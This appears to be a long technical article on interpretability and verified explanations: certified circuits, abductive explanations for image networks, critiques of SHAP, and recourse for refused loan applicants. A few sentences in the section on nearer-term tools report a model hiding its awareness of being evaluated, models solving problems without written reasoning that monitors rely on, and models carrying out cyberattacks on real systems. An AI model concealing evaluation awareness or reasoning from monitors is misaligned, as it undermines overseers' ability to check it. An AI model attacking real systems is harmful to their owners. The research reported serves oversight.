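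Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear alignments can link causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable the researcher hoped to find. With a more flexible alignment, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network a variable is.

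A sensible control is to run the same analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, because attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

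This objection applies less to the OpenAI study than to a flexible alignment, because Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose among existing latents rather than fitting a new direction to the harmful answers. They also compared the steering effects with those of random latents.

### Circuits that hold for a whole region

Patching also checks only the inputs the researcher chooses. Suppose the researcher in the loan example had used only applicants with savings. For them, "p or q" equals "H or P", so the second version would have matched the wrong algorithm on all 16 pairs. The mistake appears only when the test includes an applicant without savings.

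For some networks, a verifier can close this gap. A verifier is a program that proves that a network's output has a property for every input in a region, or finds a counterexample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use one to certify circuits. For a network f, a circuit C and a region Z, such as all images within a small distance of a given image, they require

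$$\|f_C(z)-f(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z,$$

where f_C is the network with everything outside the circuit held fixed and δ is now a chosen tolerance. Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so the team joins the network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network that feeds both the same input. The verifier then looks for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than δ.

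The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and considers its components one by one. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the rest still meets the requirement. For comparison, the team ran the same search with a check on sampled inputs in place of the proof. They did this for four small image classifiers:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
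|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held throughout their regions, with only a few more components than the sampled circuits. Most of the sampled circuits failed on images almost identical to those they had passed on.

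Hadad and colleagues also varied the values outside the circuit, because setting them to zero or to their averages is somewhat arbitrary and a circuit may work only for that choice. They used the verifier to check every combination of values that the network could produce from inputs in the region. Circuits found by the usual methods passed between 33% and 63% of the time, depending on the dataset and the choice of fixed values.

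More than one circuit can be certified for the same behavior. The paper's toy example is a network that combines the outputs of six components with XOR and always outputs its second input, x₂. One component computes x₂ by itself. Two others compute x₁ and (x₁ XOR x₂), and the XOR of their outputs is also x₂. Both circuits are correct for every input, and neither would stay correct if a component were removed.

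The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. The sampled search took less than a second per circuit, and these networks are tiny compared with a language model. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve, but for now nobody can certify a circuit for harmful advice this way.

### Complete accounts and nearer-term tools

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its main aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

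Urgency is part of the reason. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. An investigator may find a partial answer this month more useful than a full circuit in several years.

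A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's activations into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation into a short text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have preserved much of the original's information.

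During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful explanations, so a fluent explanation could still be misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

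Some researchers are more hopeful about the original project. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that people can understand most individual neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Much of the field had concluded from an early image classifier, InceptionV1, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata attributes this finding to flaws in InceptionV1's architecture and to weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

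If he is right, researchers could study a network's own components without first training a second network to untangle them. They would still have to show by intervention that the neurons they can interpret are the ones that produce the behaviour.

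## Proving which inputs fix a network's output

An experimental system for taxiing aircraft uses a camera on the right wing. Software crops each picture to the taxiway and shrinks it to 27 by 54 grey pixels. A small neural network then estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and a controller corrects the aircraft's position. Glare or a dirty lens can slightly change some of the pixels, so an engineer would want to know which pixels could change without affecting the estimate.

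SHAP would give each of the 1,458 pixels a share of the difference between this estimate and the average estimate, but a pixel with a score near zero might still matter. Testing thousands of altered pictures would give better evidence, but could miss a harmful combination of small changes. A verifier, a program that can certify a small circuit for a whole region of inputs, can rule out such combinations.

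### What a verifier proves

An engineer gives the verifier a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output. The region might be every picture in which each pixel stays within 5% of its original brightness, and the property might be that the estimate changes by less than half a metre. The verifier then proves that the property holds for the whole region, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

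Most of the networks in this research combine weighted sums with ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. One can write the loan rule as a network with a single ReLU, r:

$$\text{score}=S+H+P-1-r,\qquad r=\max(0,\;H+P-1).$$

The network approves an applicant if the score is above ½, which gives the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant. To make the features more like pixels, we let each feature take any value between 0 and 1. We want to prove that the network refuses everyone with S = 0.

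The quickest approach is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. H + P is at most 2 and r is at least 0, so the score is at most 1, which doesn't rule out a score above ½. The bound is too high because it combines the largest H + P with the smallest r, and these can't occur together.

Many verifiers handle this with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. If H + P is at most 1, then r is 0 and the score is H + P − 1, which is at most 0. If H + P is more than 1, then r is H + P − 1 and the score equals S, which is 0. The score is at most 0 in both cases, so the network always refuses.

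One ReLU gives two cases, but 100 ReLUs can give 2¹⁰⁰. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it has an answer. An incomplete verifier computes only a rough bound, like the first one above, and returns "unknown" if the bound is too loose. Both are sound, meaning they never certify a false claim.

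### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a set of features that, held at their values, guarantees the prediction however the others vary in a stated region. Abduction is reasoning from an outcome back to facts that would account for it. For an input x, a region Ω around it and a set of features A, the condition is

$$\text{for every } x'\in\Omega:\quad x'_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in A\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x).$$

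For a numerical output such as the distance from the centreline, f(x′) only has to stay within a tolerance δ of f(x). The set of all features always meets the condition, so researchers look for a minimal set, from which no feature can be dropped.

Early work let the free features take any value. In a photograph, the free pixels could then be pure noise, so researchers now usually limit each one to a small change of at most ε. The choice of allowed inputs, called the region, can alter the explanation even in the loan model. Our applicant has none of the three features. The lack of a clean history is enough by itself to force a refusal if the region contains only applicants outside the favoured postcode, but not if it contains all eight kinds of applicant.

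The usual way to find a minimal set is the deletion algorithm, which starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time. For each feature, the verifier checks whether the output stays the same when that feature and all those already freed can vary. The algorithm frees the feature if it does and keeps it fixed otherwise. One pass is enough, because freeing more features later can't remove a counterexample that already exists.

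Here is the algorithm on the refused applicant, with all eight kinds of applicant as the region:

| Order | First test | Second test | Third test | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, P | Free S: always refused | Free S and H: approved if both are 1 | Free S and P: approved if both are 1 | {H, P} |
| H, P, S | Free H: always refused | Free H and P: always refused | Free all three: approved if all are 1 | {S} |

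Both explanations are minimal. A loan requires savings and either a clean history or a favoured postcode, so lacking savings is enough for a refusal, and so is lacking both of the others. {H, P} leaves out savings, the feature with by far the largest SHAP score. Testing S first gives {H, P}, and the other four orders give {S}. {S} is smaller, but a run that returns {H, P} doesn't show that a different order would have led to a smaller set. Finding the smallest explanation for a large network usually takes far too much computation.

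The algorithm also can't save time by testing each feature separately and freeing all those that pass. Either S or H can vary alone without changing the refusal, but if both vary, the network approves an applicant with savings and a clean history.

### VeriX on digits, road signs and a taxiway

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the deletion algorithm to image networks. It blanks or inverts each pixel, records how much the network's confidence falls, and then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. This ranking is a simple kind of attribution, but a bad ranking can only make the explanation larger, not invalid. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, explanations averaged 180.6 pixels with the sensitivity order and 294.2 with a random order.

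They compared VeriX with Anchors, which uses sampling to look for segments of an image that nearly always secure the prediction:

| Method | Digits: pixels fixed | Digits: seconds | Road signs: pixels fixed | Road signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 | 175 | 357.0 | 854 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 | 557.7 | 26 |

To test the Anchors explanations, the team kept the chosen segments of each picture and replaced the rest with parts of other pictures. The prediction stayed the same through 1,000 replacements per picture for only 37% of the digit explanations and 15% of the road sign explanations. The network classified one altered "keep right" sign as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence.

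VeriX's explanations come with a proof, but it covers only much smaller changes, of up to 5% per pixel for digits and 0.5% for road signs, so the explanations might well have failed the replacement test too. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison because it defines sufficiency in terms of small changes. Even by that definition, Anchors' explanations were sufficient for only 25% of digits, 17% of road signs and 3% of pictures of everyday objects.

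VeriX often includes pixels from the black background of a digit in its explanations. In a picture of a 2, for example, certain pixels have to stay black because the network might classify the image as a 0 or a 3 if they turned white. Integrated Gradients with an all-black baseline would give every black pixel a score of zero, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. The scores correctly divide the difference in output between the image and the baseline, but they don't show that the network relies on those pixels being black.

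The same thing happens on the taxiway. Wu and colleagues allowed changes of 5% and found that the explanations traced the centreline and a more distant line. Some explanations also included the bottom middle of the image, and the team thinks this is because the network has to detect the absence of the centreline as well as its presence.

The proof doesn't support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that modest changes in brightness, such as those caused by the weather, would leave the estimate acceptably close. The guarantee holds only if the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, and a change in the weather would probably brighten or darken those too. To cover the weather, an engineer would have to run the verifier on a region in which every pixel can change, and if the property held there, the explanation would contain no pixels.

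An incomplete verifier can make this process faster, but the explanations get larger. Suppose a program has only the rough range calculation for the loan network and tests H, P and S in that order. It can free H. When it tries to free P as well, it gets the useless upper bound of 1, so it leaves P fixed. It ends with {S, P}, which guarantees the refusal but contains an unnecessary feature. With an incomplete verifier, VeriX took 106 seconds per digit instead of 175, and the average explanation grew from 180.6 pixels to 330.8.

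### Freeing pixels in batches

VeriX calls the verifier once for every pixel. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free large groups of pixels together and splits a group in half when the proof fails. It still needs an order for the pixels and relies on an exact verifier that runs only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips that make neural networks fast. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a project by Airbus and research partners, avoids both problems in the main part of its method.

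FAME is based on linear bounds. A range calculation keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, but a linear bound also keeps track of which inputs the value depends on. In the loan network, r is never negative, so

$$\text{score}\le S+H+P-1.$$

The right-hand side is −1 for the refused applicant and must rise by more than 3/2 to exceed ½. Each feature can add at most 1, so the program can free any one feature but not two. It therefore correctly avoids freeing S and H together, without testing the pair separately.

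It also prevents the program from freeing H and P together, which would be safe. A better bound solves this. Since r is never less than H + P − 1, the score is never more than S. Freeing H and P adds nothing to this bound, but freeing S can add 1, and there is only room for ½. The program can therefore free H and P in one step, which leaves {S}.

An image classifier has several rival classes, and none of them may overtake the predicted class c. For each rival i, the linear bound gives bᵢ, an upper bound on the rival's lead at the original image, and cᵢⱼ, the most that pixel j can add to that lead. The program may free a batch of pixels B if

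$$\max_{i\ne c}\Bigl(b_i+\sum_{j\in B}c_{ij}\Bigr)\le 0.$$

Choosing the largest such batch is a knapsack problem with a separate weight limit for each rival. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, so FAME normally uses a greedy rule. It scores each pixel by the largest share of any rival's limit that the pixel would use up. It then frees pixels in order from the lowest score to the highest, skipping any that would break a limit.

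Suppose there is room for 10 against the first rival and 20 against the second. Pixel A would add 2 and 8, pixel B 7 and 4, and pixel C 3 and 3. The largest share of the room that each pixel would use against either rival is 40% for A, 70% for B and 30% for C. FAME frees C and then A, for totals of 5 and 11. Adding B would bring the first total to 12, which exceeds the limit of 10, so B stays fixed. In a single round on real networks, the greedy rule was about ten times as fast as an exact solver, and its explanations were at most about 9 pixels larger on average.

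The bounds are often very loose when every pixel can vary at once, so FAME also calculates them for smaller regions in which at most m pixels can vary in addition to those already freed. It tries different values of m, frees the largest batch it finds, recalculates the bounds and repeats. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels individually. The result is minimal only relative to the linear bounds, so a user who wants true minimality has to run VeriX+ afterwards.

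Boumazouza and colleagues tested the method on four small networks, with changes of up to 5% for digits and 1% for road signs:

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 pixels, 13.9 s | 225.1 pixels, 8.8 s | 224.4 pixels, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 pixels, 56.7 s | 122.1 pixels, 5.6 s | 113.5 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Road signs, fully connected | 313.4 pixels, 56.2 s | 332.7 pixels, 5.3 s | 332.7 pixels, 9.3 s |
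| Road signs, convolutional | 338.3 pixels, 185.0 s | 322.4 pixels, 7.4 s | 322.4 pixels, 138.1 s |

On the convolutional road-sign network, FAME alone was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and produced slightly smaller explanations. A final run of VeriX+ to prove them minimal added about 130 seconds, which removed most of the speed advantage. It left the average size unchanged.

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller, but on the fully connected road-sign network they were about 6% larger, even after the final run. By then both methods had produced minimal explanations, though different ones, as the two orders did for the refused applicant.

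The team also tried a deeper network for everyday objects, on which the exact method ran out of time or memory. One pass of FAME freed only about 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated passes freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper gives a lower average of 241 for the full method, although its extra steps should only free more pixels. In the fully connected road-sign network, explanations averaged 243 pixels after one round and 333 after repeated rounds, when they should have shrunk. The averages might cover different sets of images, but the paper doesn't explain either discrepancy, so I would trust its timings more than its exact sizes.

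### Smaller networks, reused work and chosen errors

Bassan and colleagues save time by shrinking the network. Their program merges neurons that behave similarly in the region and calculates how much error this could introduce. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too imprecise to prove that a pixel can be freed, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method reduced the average time by 41% for digits, 36% for everyday objects and 56% for road signs, though the road-sign explanations still took almost three hours each.

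*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a program that reuses the case splits from the previous proof because each query is nearly the same as the one before. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the altered image that came closest to changing the last decision and varies only the new pixel. It also stops testing groups of pixels once they are unlikely to succeed. On a road-sign network with 100 ReLUs, these changes cut the average time to 30 seconds, from 477 seconds for a search like that of VeriX+.

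On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. The standard algorithm then keeps the pixel fixed, just as it does when the verifier finds a counterexample. For a digit network with 230,000 ReLUs, the algorithm took about four hours per image and fixed 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier found no counterexample for any of the 452, so the user couldn't tell which of them mattered.

De Palma and colleagues therefore put pixels for which the verifier reaches no result in a separate category, "unknown", and let them vary in later queries. This makes the region larger and counterexamples easier to find. The new explanations took 74 minutes and averaged 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample and 249 were unknown. Fixing all 457 still guarantees the prediction. These figures come from only three images, but the categories are useful regardless because they separate evidence about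 the network from the limits of the verifier.

Checking for only one kind of mistake also saves effort. For a car that sees a stop sign, mistaking it for a "60 kph" sign would be much worse than mistaking it for "no passing". In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) let the user specify the dangerous mistake. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for "60 kph". It then finds the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by ε without "60 kph" overtaking "stop". Binary search finds this run in about 12 calls to the verifier for a small colour image. ViTaX took 47 seconds per road sign, compared with 1,536 seconds for VeriX on the same network.

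The paper also compares the sizes of the explanations, 31 pixels for ViTaX and 765 for VeriX, and treats the smaller number as better. This is misleading because VeriX's set contains the pixels that must stay fixed, while ViTaX's contains pixels that may change, so a larger ViTaX set would be a stronger guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the named mistake, and the same changes could still make the network classify the stop sign as "no passing".

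### Do Shapley values rank the wrong features first?

A feature is strictly irrelevant to a decision if it is in none of the minimal abductive explanations. In the loan model, all three features are relevant to the refusal, since S is in one explanation and H and P are in the other. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that SHAP can give irrelevant features higher scores than relevant ones.

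One example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The input is 0 for every feature and the output is 0. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone changes the output, but changing feature 1 alone doesn't. The only minimal explanation is {2, 3, 4}, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

A lender's rule can have the same structure. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with an open fraud alert and approves anyone else who has savings, a clean history or a guarantor. An applicant with no alert and none of those three things is refused. Lacking all three guarantees the refusal, and if any one of them could vary, the applicant might be approved. The absence of an alert isn't needed for the guarantee, because the applicant would be refused with an alert too.

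To calculate the SHAP scores, treat all 16 kinds of applicant as equally likely. Half of them have no alert, and 7/8 of those have at least one asset, so the average approval is 7/16. The alert feature is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth in the order in which SHAP reveals the features:

| Missing assets already known | Expected approval before | Expected approval after learning that there is no alert | Change |
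|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/16 | 7/8 | +7/16 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 3/4 | +3/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average change is +17/64. By completeness, the four scores must sum to −7/16, so the three missing assets share −45/64, or −15/64 each. The irrelevant feature's score, +17/64, is therefore the largest in magnitude.

Marques-Silva and Huang add that minimal explanations are closely related to minimal changes. In the loan model, the smallest sets of features whose change can reverse the refusal are {S, H} and {S, P}. Every minimal explanation shares at least one feature with every minimal change, and the relation is such that a feature in no minimal explanation is in no minimal change. The new lender's applicant could get a loan by gaining any one asset, and the fraud alert is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that people shouldn't rely on Shapley values to rank features,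 especially in areas such as medicine.

A defender of SHAP can reply that the two notions measure different things. SHAP divides up the difference between this applicant's output and the average. Before one knows that an applicant has no assets, learning that they have no alert doubles their expected chance of approval, so a large positive score is reasonable. The sign also indicates that this feature counted in the applicant's favour. Abductive explanations don't depend on how likely each input is. Changing the decision for just one strange input among billions can be enough to make a feature relevant.

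I find this reply convincing as a defence of the arithmetic, but it also confirms the criticism of how people use the scores. Someone who took the feature with the largest SHAP score, ignoring its sign, as the main reason for the refusal would tell this applicant that they were refused because they had no fraud alert. Even someone who kept track of the signs couldn't tell from the scores that the three missing assets together are enough to guarantee the refusal.

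### What a proof leaves open

The user has to choose the region, and often no choice is obviously right. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that changing every pixel at once by 1% could not alter the prediction, so the explanation was empty. When they allowed unlimited changes, they could free only a few pixels. They suggest colouring each pixel by the largest change at which it can still be free, which is more informative than a single explanation but requires many more proofs. Limits on individual pixels also describe some real changes badly. If the camera moves slightly, almost every pixel near an edge changes, including those that the explanation holds fixed.

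Large explanations are hard to read. "No savings" is easy to understand, but a set of 322 pixels out of 1,024 is itself an image that the reader has to interpret. Explanations should be easier to read for tabular data with a few meaningful features. Wu and colleagues propose using explanations to look for bias, for example by checking whether the explanation of a skin diagnosis includes the patient's skin tone.

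If skin tone appears in a minimal explanation, that is strong evidence that it affects the output, because the verifier has found a case in which varying it matters. Its absence from one minimal explanation is much weaker evidence that it is irrelevant. For example, a lender could explain the refusal with {S}, which leaves out the postcode, although the postcode is in the other minimal explanation. Showing that a feature is irrelevant requires checking all the minimal explanations, and a large network can have an enormous number of them.

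Network size limits these proofs in practice. FaVeX took 21 seconds per digit on a network with 20 ReLUs, 48 seconds with 100, about 10 minutes with 25,000 and 74 minutes with 230,000. The larger networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify, and most of the fixed pixels on the largest one were still unknown. The taxiing network, with only 30 hidden units, is easily small enough for this kind of proof, but a large language model is too big.

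A proof about a model also doesn't show that the model is right. The taxiing network's estimates were off by an average of 0.82 metres on test pictures, although the errors in the six published examples were at most 0.20 metres. A verifier can prove that an estimate is stable without any information about the aircraft's true position. Likewise, the lender approves applicants who have savings and a favoured postcode but no clean payment history, which the experts in the earlier example considered a mistake. For these applicants, {S, P} is a minimal explanation that guarantees approval whatever their payment history.

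## Telling a refused applicant what to change

A verifier can prove that the loan model refuses anyone without savings, but savings alone aren't enough for a loan. The applicant also needs either a clean payment history or a favoured postcode, and may be able to get some of these but not others. Research on this problem studies recourse, a set of actions that a person can take to get a different decision. The law on credit refusals, by contrast, is mostly about why the lender refused.

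### What lenders have to disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of the specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal ones. The regulation's official commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against them. For example, a letter can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

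The commentary also says that a lender with a points system can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed. The lender names the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below those people's average. This is feature attribution with a baseline, and it suits a model that adds up points. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) says that lenders now commonly use feature attribution with more complicated models too, listing the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores.

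The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance from 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't escape this duty by using an algorithm too complex to explain, or by ticking the nearest reason on a standard form when the real reason is different. The duty comes from the Act, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew its guidance.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It added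 that one way to comply could be to state how far a change in the data would have led to a different result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a newer right for people significantly affected by a decision that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except when the system is used to detect fraud.

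It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025). But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1. A bank could therefore argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can invoke Article 86 against it before then. The amended wording, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't settle the question.

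Article 86 may not add much, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that it will remain secondary to the GDPR. The GDPR may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to it. These were still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

None of these rules clearly gives a refused applicant a right to be told what to change. The Court of Justice came closest when it said an explanation could describe how different data would have changed the result, but it mentioned this only as one possible form of explanation. A list of reasons can be accurate and complete even if the applicant can't change anything on it.

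Such a list is still useful because, as Cheon and colleagues point out, reasons can also reveal discrimination or a mistake in the lender's records. If the lender has confused the applicant with someone who missed payments, the applicant needs to know that payment history was a reason for the refusal, even though nobody can change their past payments. A lender that disclosed only changeable features would leave that reason out.

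### Counterfactual explanations

A bank that gives a counterfactual explanation might tell someone who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in 2017, partly because a company can provide them without revealing how its model works. They treat the search as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

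Here x is the applicant, x′ is the altered applicant and y′ is the output that would mean approval. The squared term penalises an x′ whose output differs from y′, and d penalises distance from x. In practice, the program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The choice of d determines which change counts as small. Wachter and colleagues add up the changes to the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data:

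$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the feature's median. Suppose an applicant is 30 points short in a points system that gives 3 points for each unit of savings and 6 for each year of account history. Ten more units of savings would be enough, and so would five more years. If the MADs are 20 units and 2.5 years, the distances are 0.5 and 2, so the program suggests saving.

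That may be good advice, but the formula only compares the change with the spread in the population, and includes nothing about this applicant's ability to save.

For the loan applicant with none of the three features, the search could add either savings and a clean history or savings and a favoured postcode, since both take two changes. A counterfactual explanation describes a different applicant who would get the loan, and the refused applicant may be unable to make the changes needed to match.

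### From a different input to an action

Ustun, Spangher and Liu, in their 2019 work on actionable recourse, replaced the nearby input with an action. An action a is a list of changes to the applicant's features, and the program looks for the cheapest one that works:

$$\min_a\;\text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=1,\quad a\in A(x).$$

The action set A(x) contains only changes the applicant could make. For instance, it excludes lowering the applicant's age or removing a degree they already have.

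One measure of an action's cost is the largest percentile shift it requires in any feature. Raising savings from the 30th percentile of the population to the 45th has a cost of 0.15. If the applicant must also move another feature from the 50th percentile to the 90th, the whole action has a cost of 0.40. This measure is easier to interpret than a sum of distances, but it is based on the population and not on the applicant's own circumstances.

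Their method works for linear models, where a standard solver for integer programs can find the easiest action that would reverse the refusal or prove that none exists. Suppose the loan applicant's missed payments will stay on record and the applicant can't move house. Only savings can change, and if the lender refuses the applicant with or without them, the solver can prove that there is no recourse.

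SHAP still gives savings the largest negative score, −5/24. If the lender's letter named insufficient savings as the main reason, the applicant might save for years, reapply and get another refusal. Another refused applicant, who has a clean history but neither savings nor a favoured postcode, has a SHAP score of −5/12 for savings. That applicant's letter would give the same main reason, but in this case saving would get them the loan.

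### Certifying that there is no recourse

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, extended such proofs to any kind of model, provided that its features take a limited number of values. They first compute the reachable set, which contains all the feature values that a person could attain through permitted actions:

$$R_A(x)=\{x+a : a\in A(x)\}.$$

They then run the model on every member of the set. If it approves any of them, the applicant has recourse. If it refuses them all, the applicant cannot change the refusal. If the program has found only part of the set and the model refuses every member found, the result is inconclusive.

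The loan applicant who can change only savings has two points in the reachable set, which are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) in the order S, H, P. Running the model on both shows that it refuses both, which proves that the applicant has no recourse. If history and postcode could also change, the set would contain all eight kinds of applicant, including the three that the lender approves.

Most of the work is in enforcing constraints that link several features. If an applicant's years of account history rise by two, their age must also rise by two. Someone who becomes married must stop being single, and a person without a job can't work 40 hours a week. The program writes these constraints as equations and uses a solver to find the smallest permitted action. It then excludes that action and runs the solver again, repeating until no permitted actions are left. It handles unconnected groups of features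 separately and combines the results, which greatly reduces the computation.

The reachable set depends only on the person and the constraints, so a lender can compute it once and use it to check many models. Sometimes the lender can check a model without running it. Suppose a dataset contains 100 people who repaid, and 12 of them have feature values in the applicant's reachable set. A model that refused everyone in the set would wrongly refuse at least those 12. If a model wrongly refuses only 8 of the 100, it must approve at least one of the 12, and the applicant could reach that person's feature values.

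Kothari and colleagues tested three kinds of model on public credit data. They used only constraints that nobody would dispute, such as those on age and marital status, so real applicants probably have fewer options than these results imply. Cheon and colleagues later repeated the analysis on the same data. The table gives the share of refused applicants who had no recourse. Only the figures for XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, differ between the two papers.

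| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost (Kothari and colleagues) | XGBoost (Cheon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit, 5,842 people | 22.2% | 31.3% | 22.3% | 53.1% |
| German credit, 1,000 people | 7.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 120,268 people | 15.6% | 0.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |

The type of model is a poor guide to how many refusals will be fixed, so a lender would have to check the particular model it plans to use. Kothari and colleagues' XGBoost model for home-equity credit produced fewer fixed refusals than their random forest, and they note that the two predicted repayment about equally well. In the later paper, however, XGBoost had the highest share of fixed refusals on the same data, presumably because the two teams trained it differently.

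Even a carefully built model can produce fixed refusals. One of the paper's examples uses two features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. The most accurate rule refuses only people for whom both are true, and neither can change from yes to no. All 42 of these people therefore have no way to get approved, including 15 who would have repaid. The lender won't discover its mistake about those 15, because it sees repayments only from people it approves.

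Existing recourse programs often failed to detect fixed refusals. DiCE, a widely used program for finding counterfactuals, suggested an impossible action to 42.1% of the applicants the XGBoost model refused home-equity credit. It suggested nothing to another 42.7%, about half of whom had recourse. Ustun and colleagues' 2019 method suggested impossible actions to 41.1% of the applicants the linear model refused, because it can't enforce constraints that link features. When Kothari and colleagues ran it with only simple constraints, about 99% of refused applicants seemed to have recourse.

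A user could easily spot some of these errors, such as advice to become younger, but others are harder to see. About 27% of applicants in the DiCE example received an action that changed at least five features, and someone would have to check whether the changes were compatible.

### Responsiveness scores

US lenders usually send a short list of features and no plan of action. Cheon and colleagues keep this format but choose the features differently. For each feature j, they find the reachable set R_j, which contains every profile the person could attain by changing that feature, along with any changes that necessarily follow. The responsiveness score is the share of those profiles that the model approves:

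$$\mu_j(x)=\frac{1}{|R_j(x)|}\sum_{x'\in R_j(x)}\mathbf 1[f(x')=1].$$

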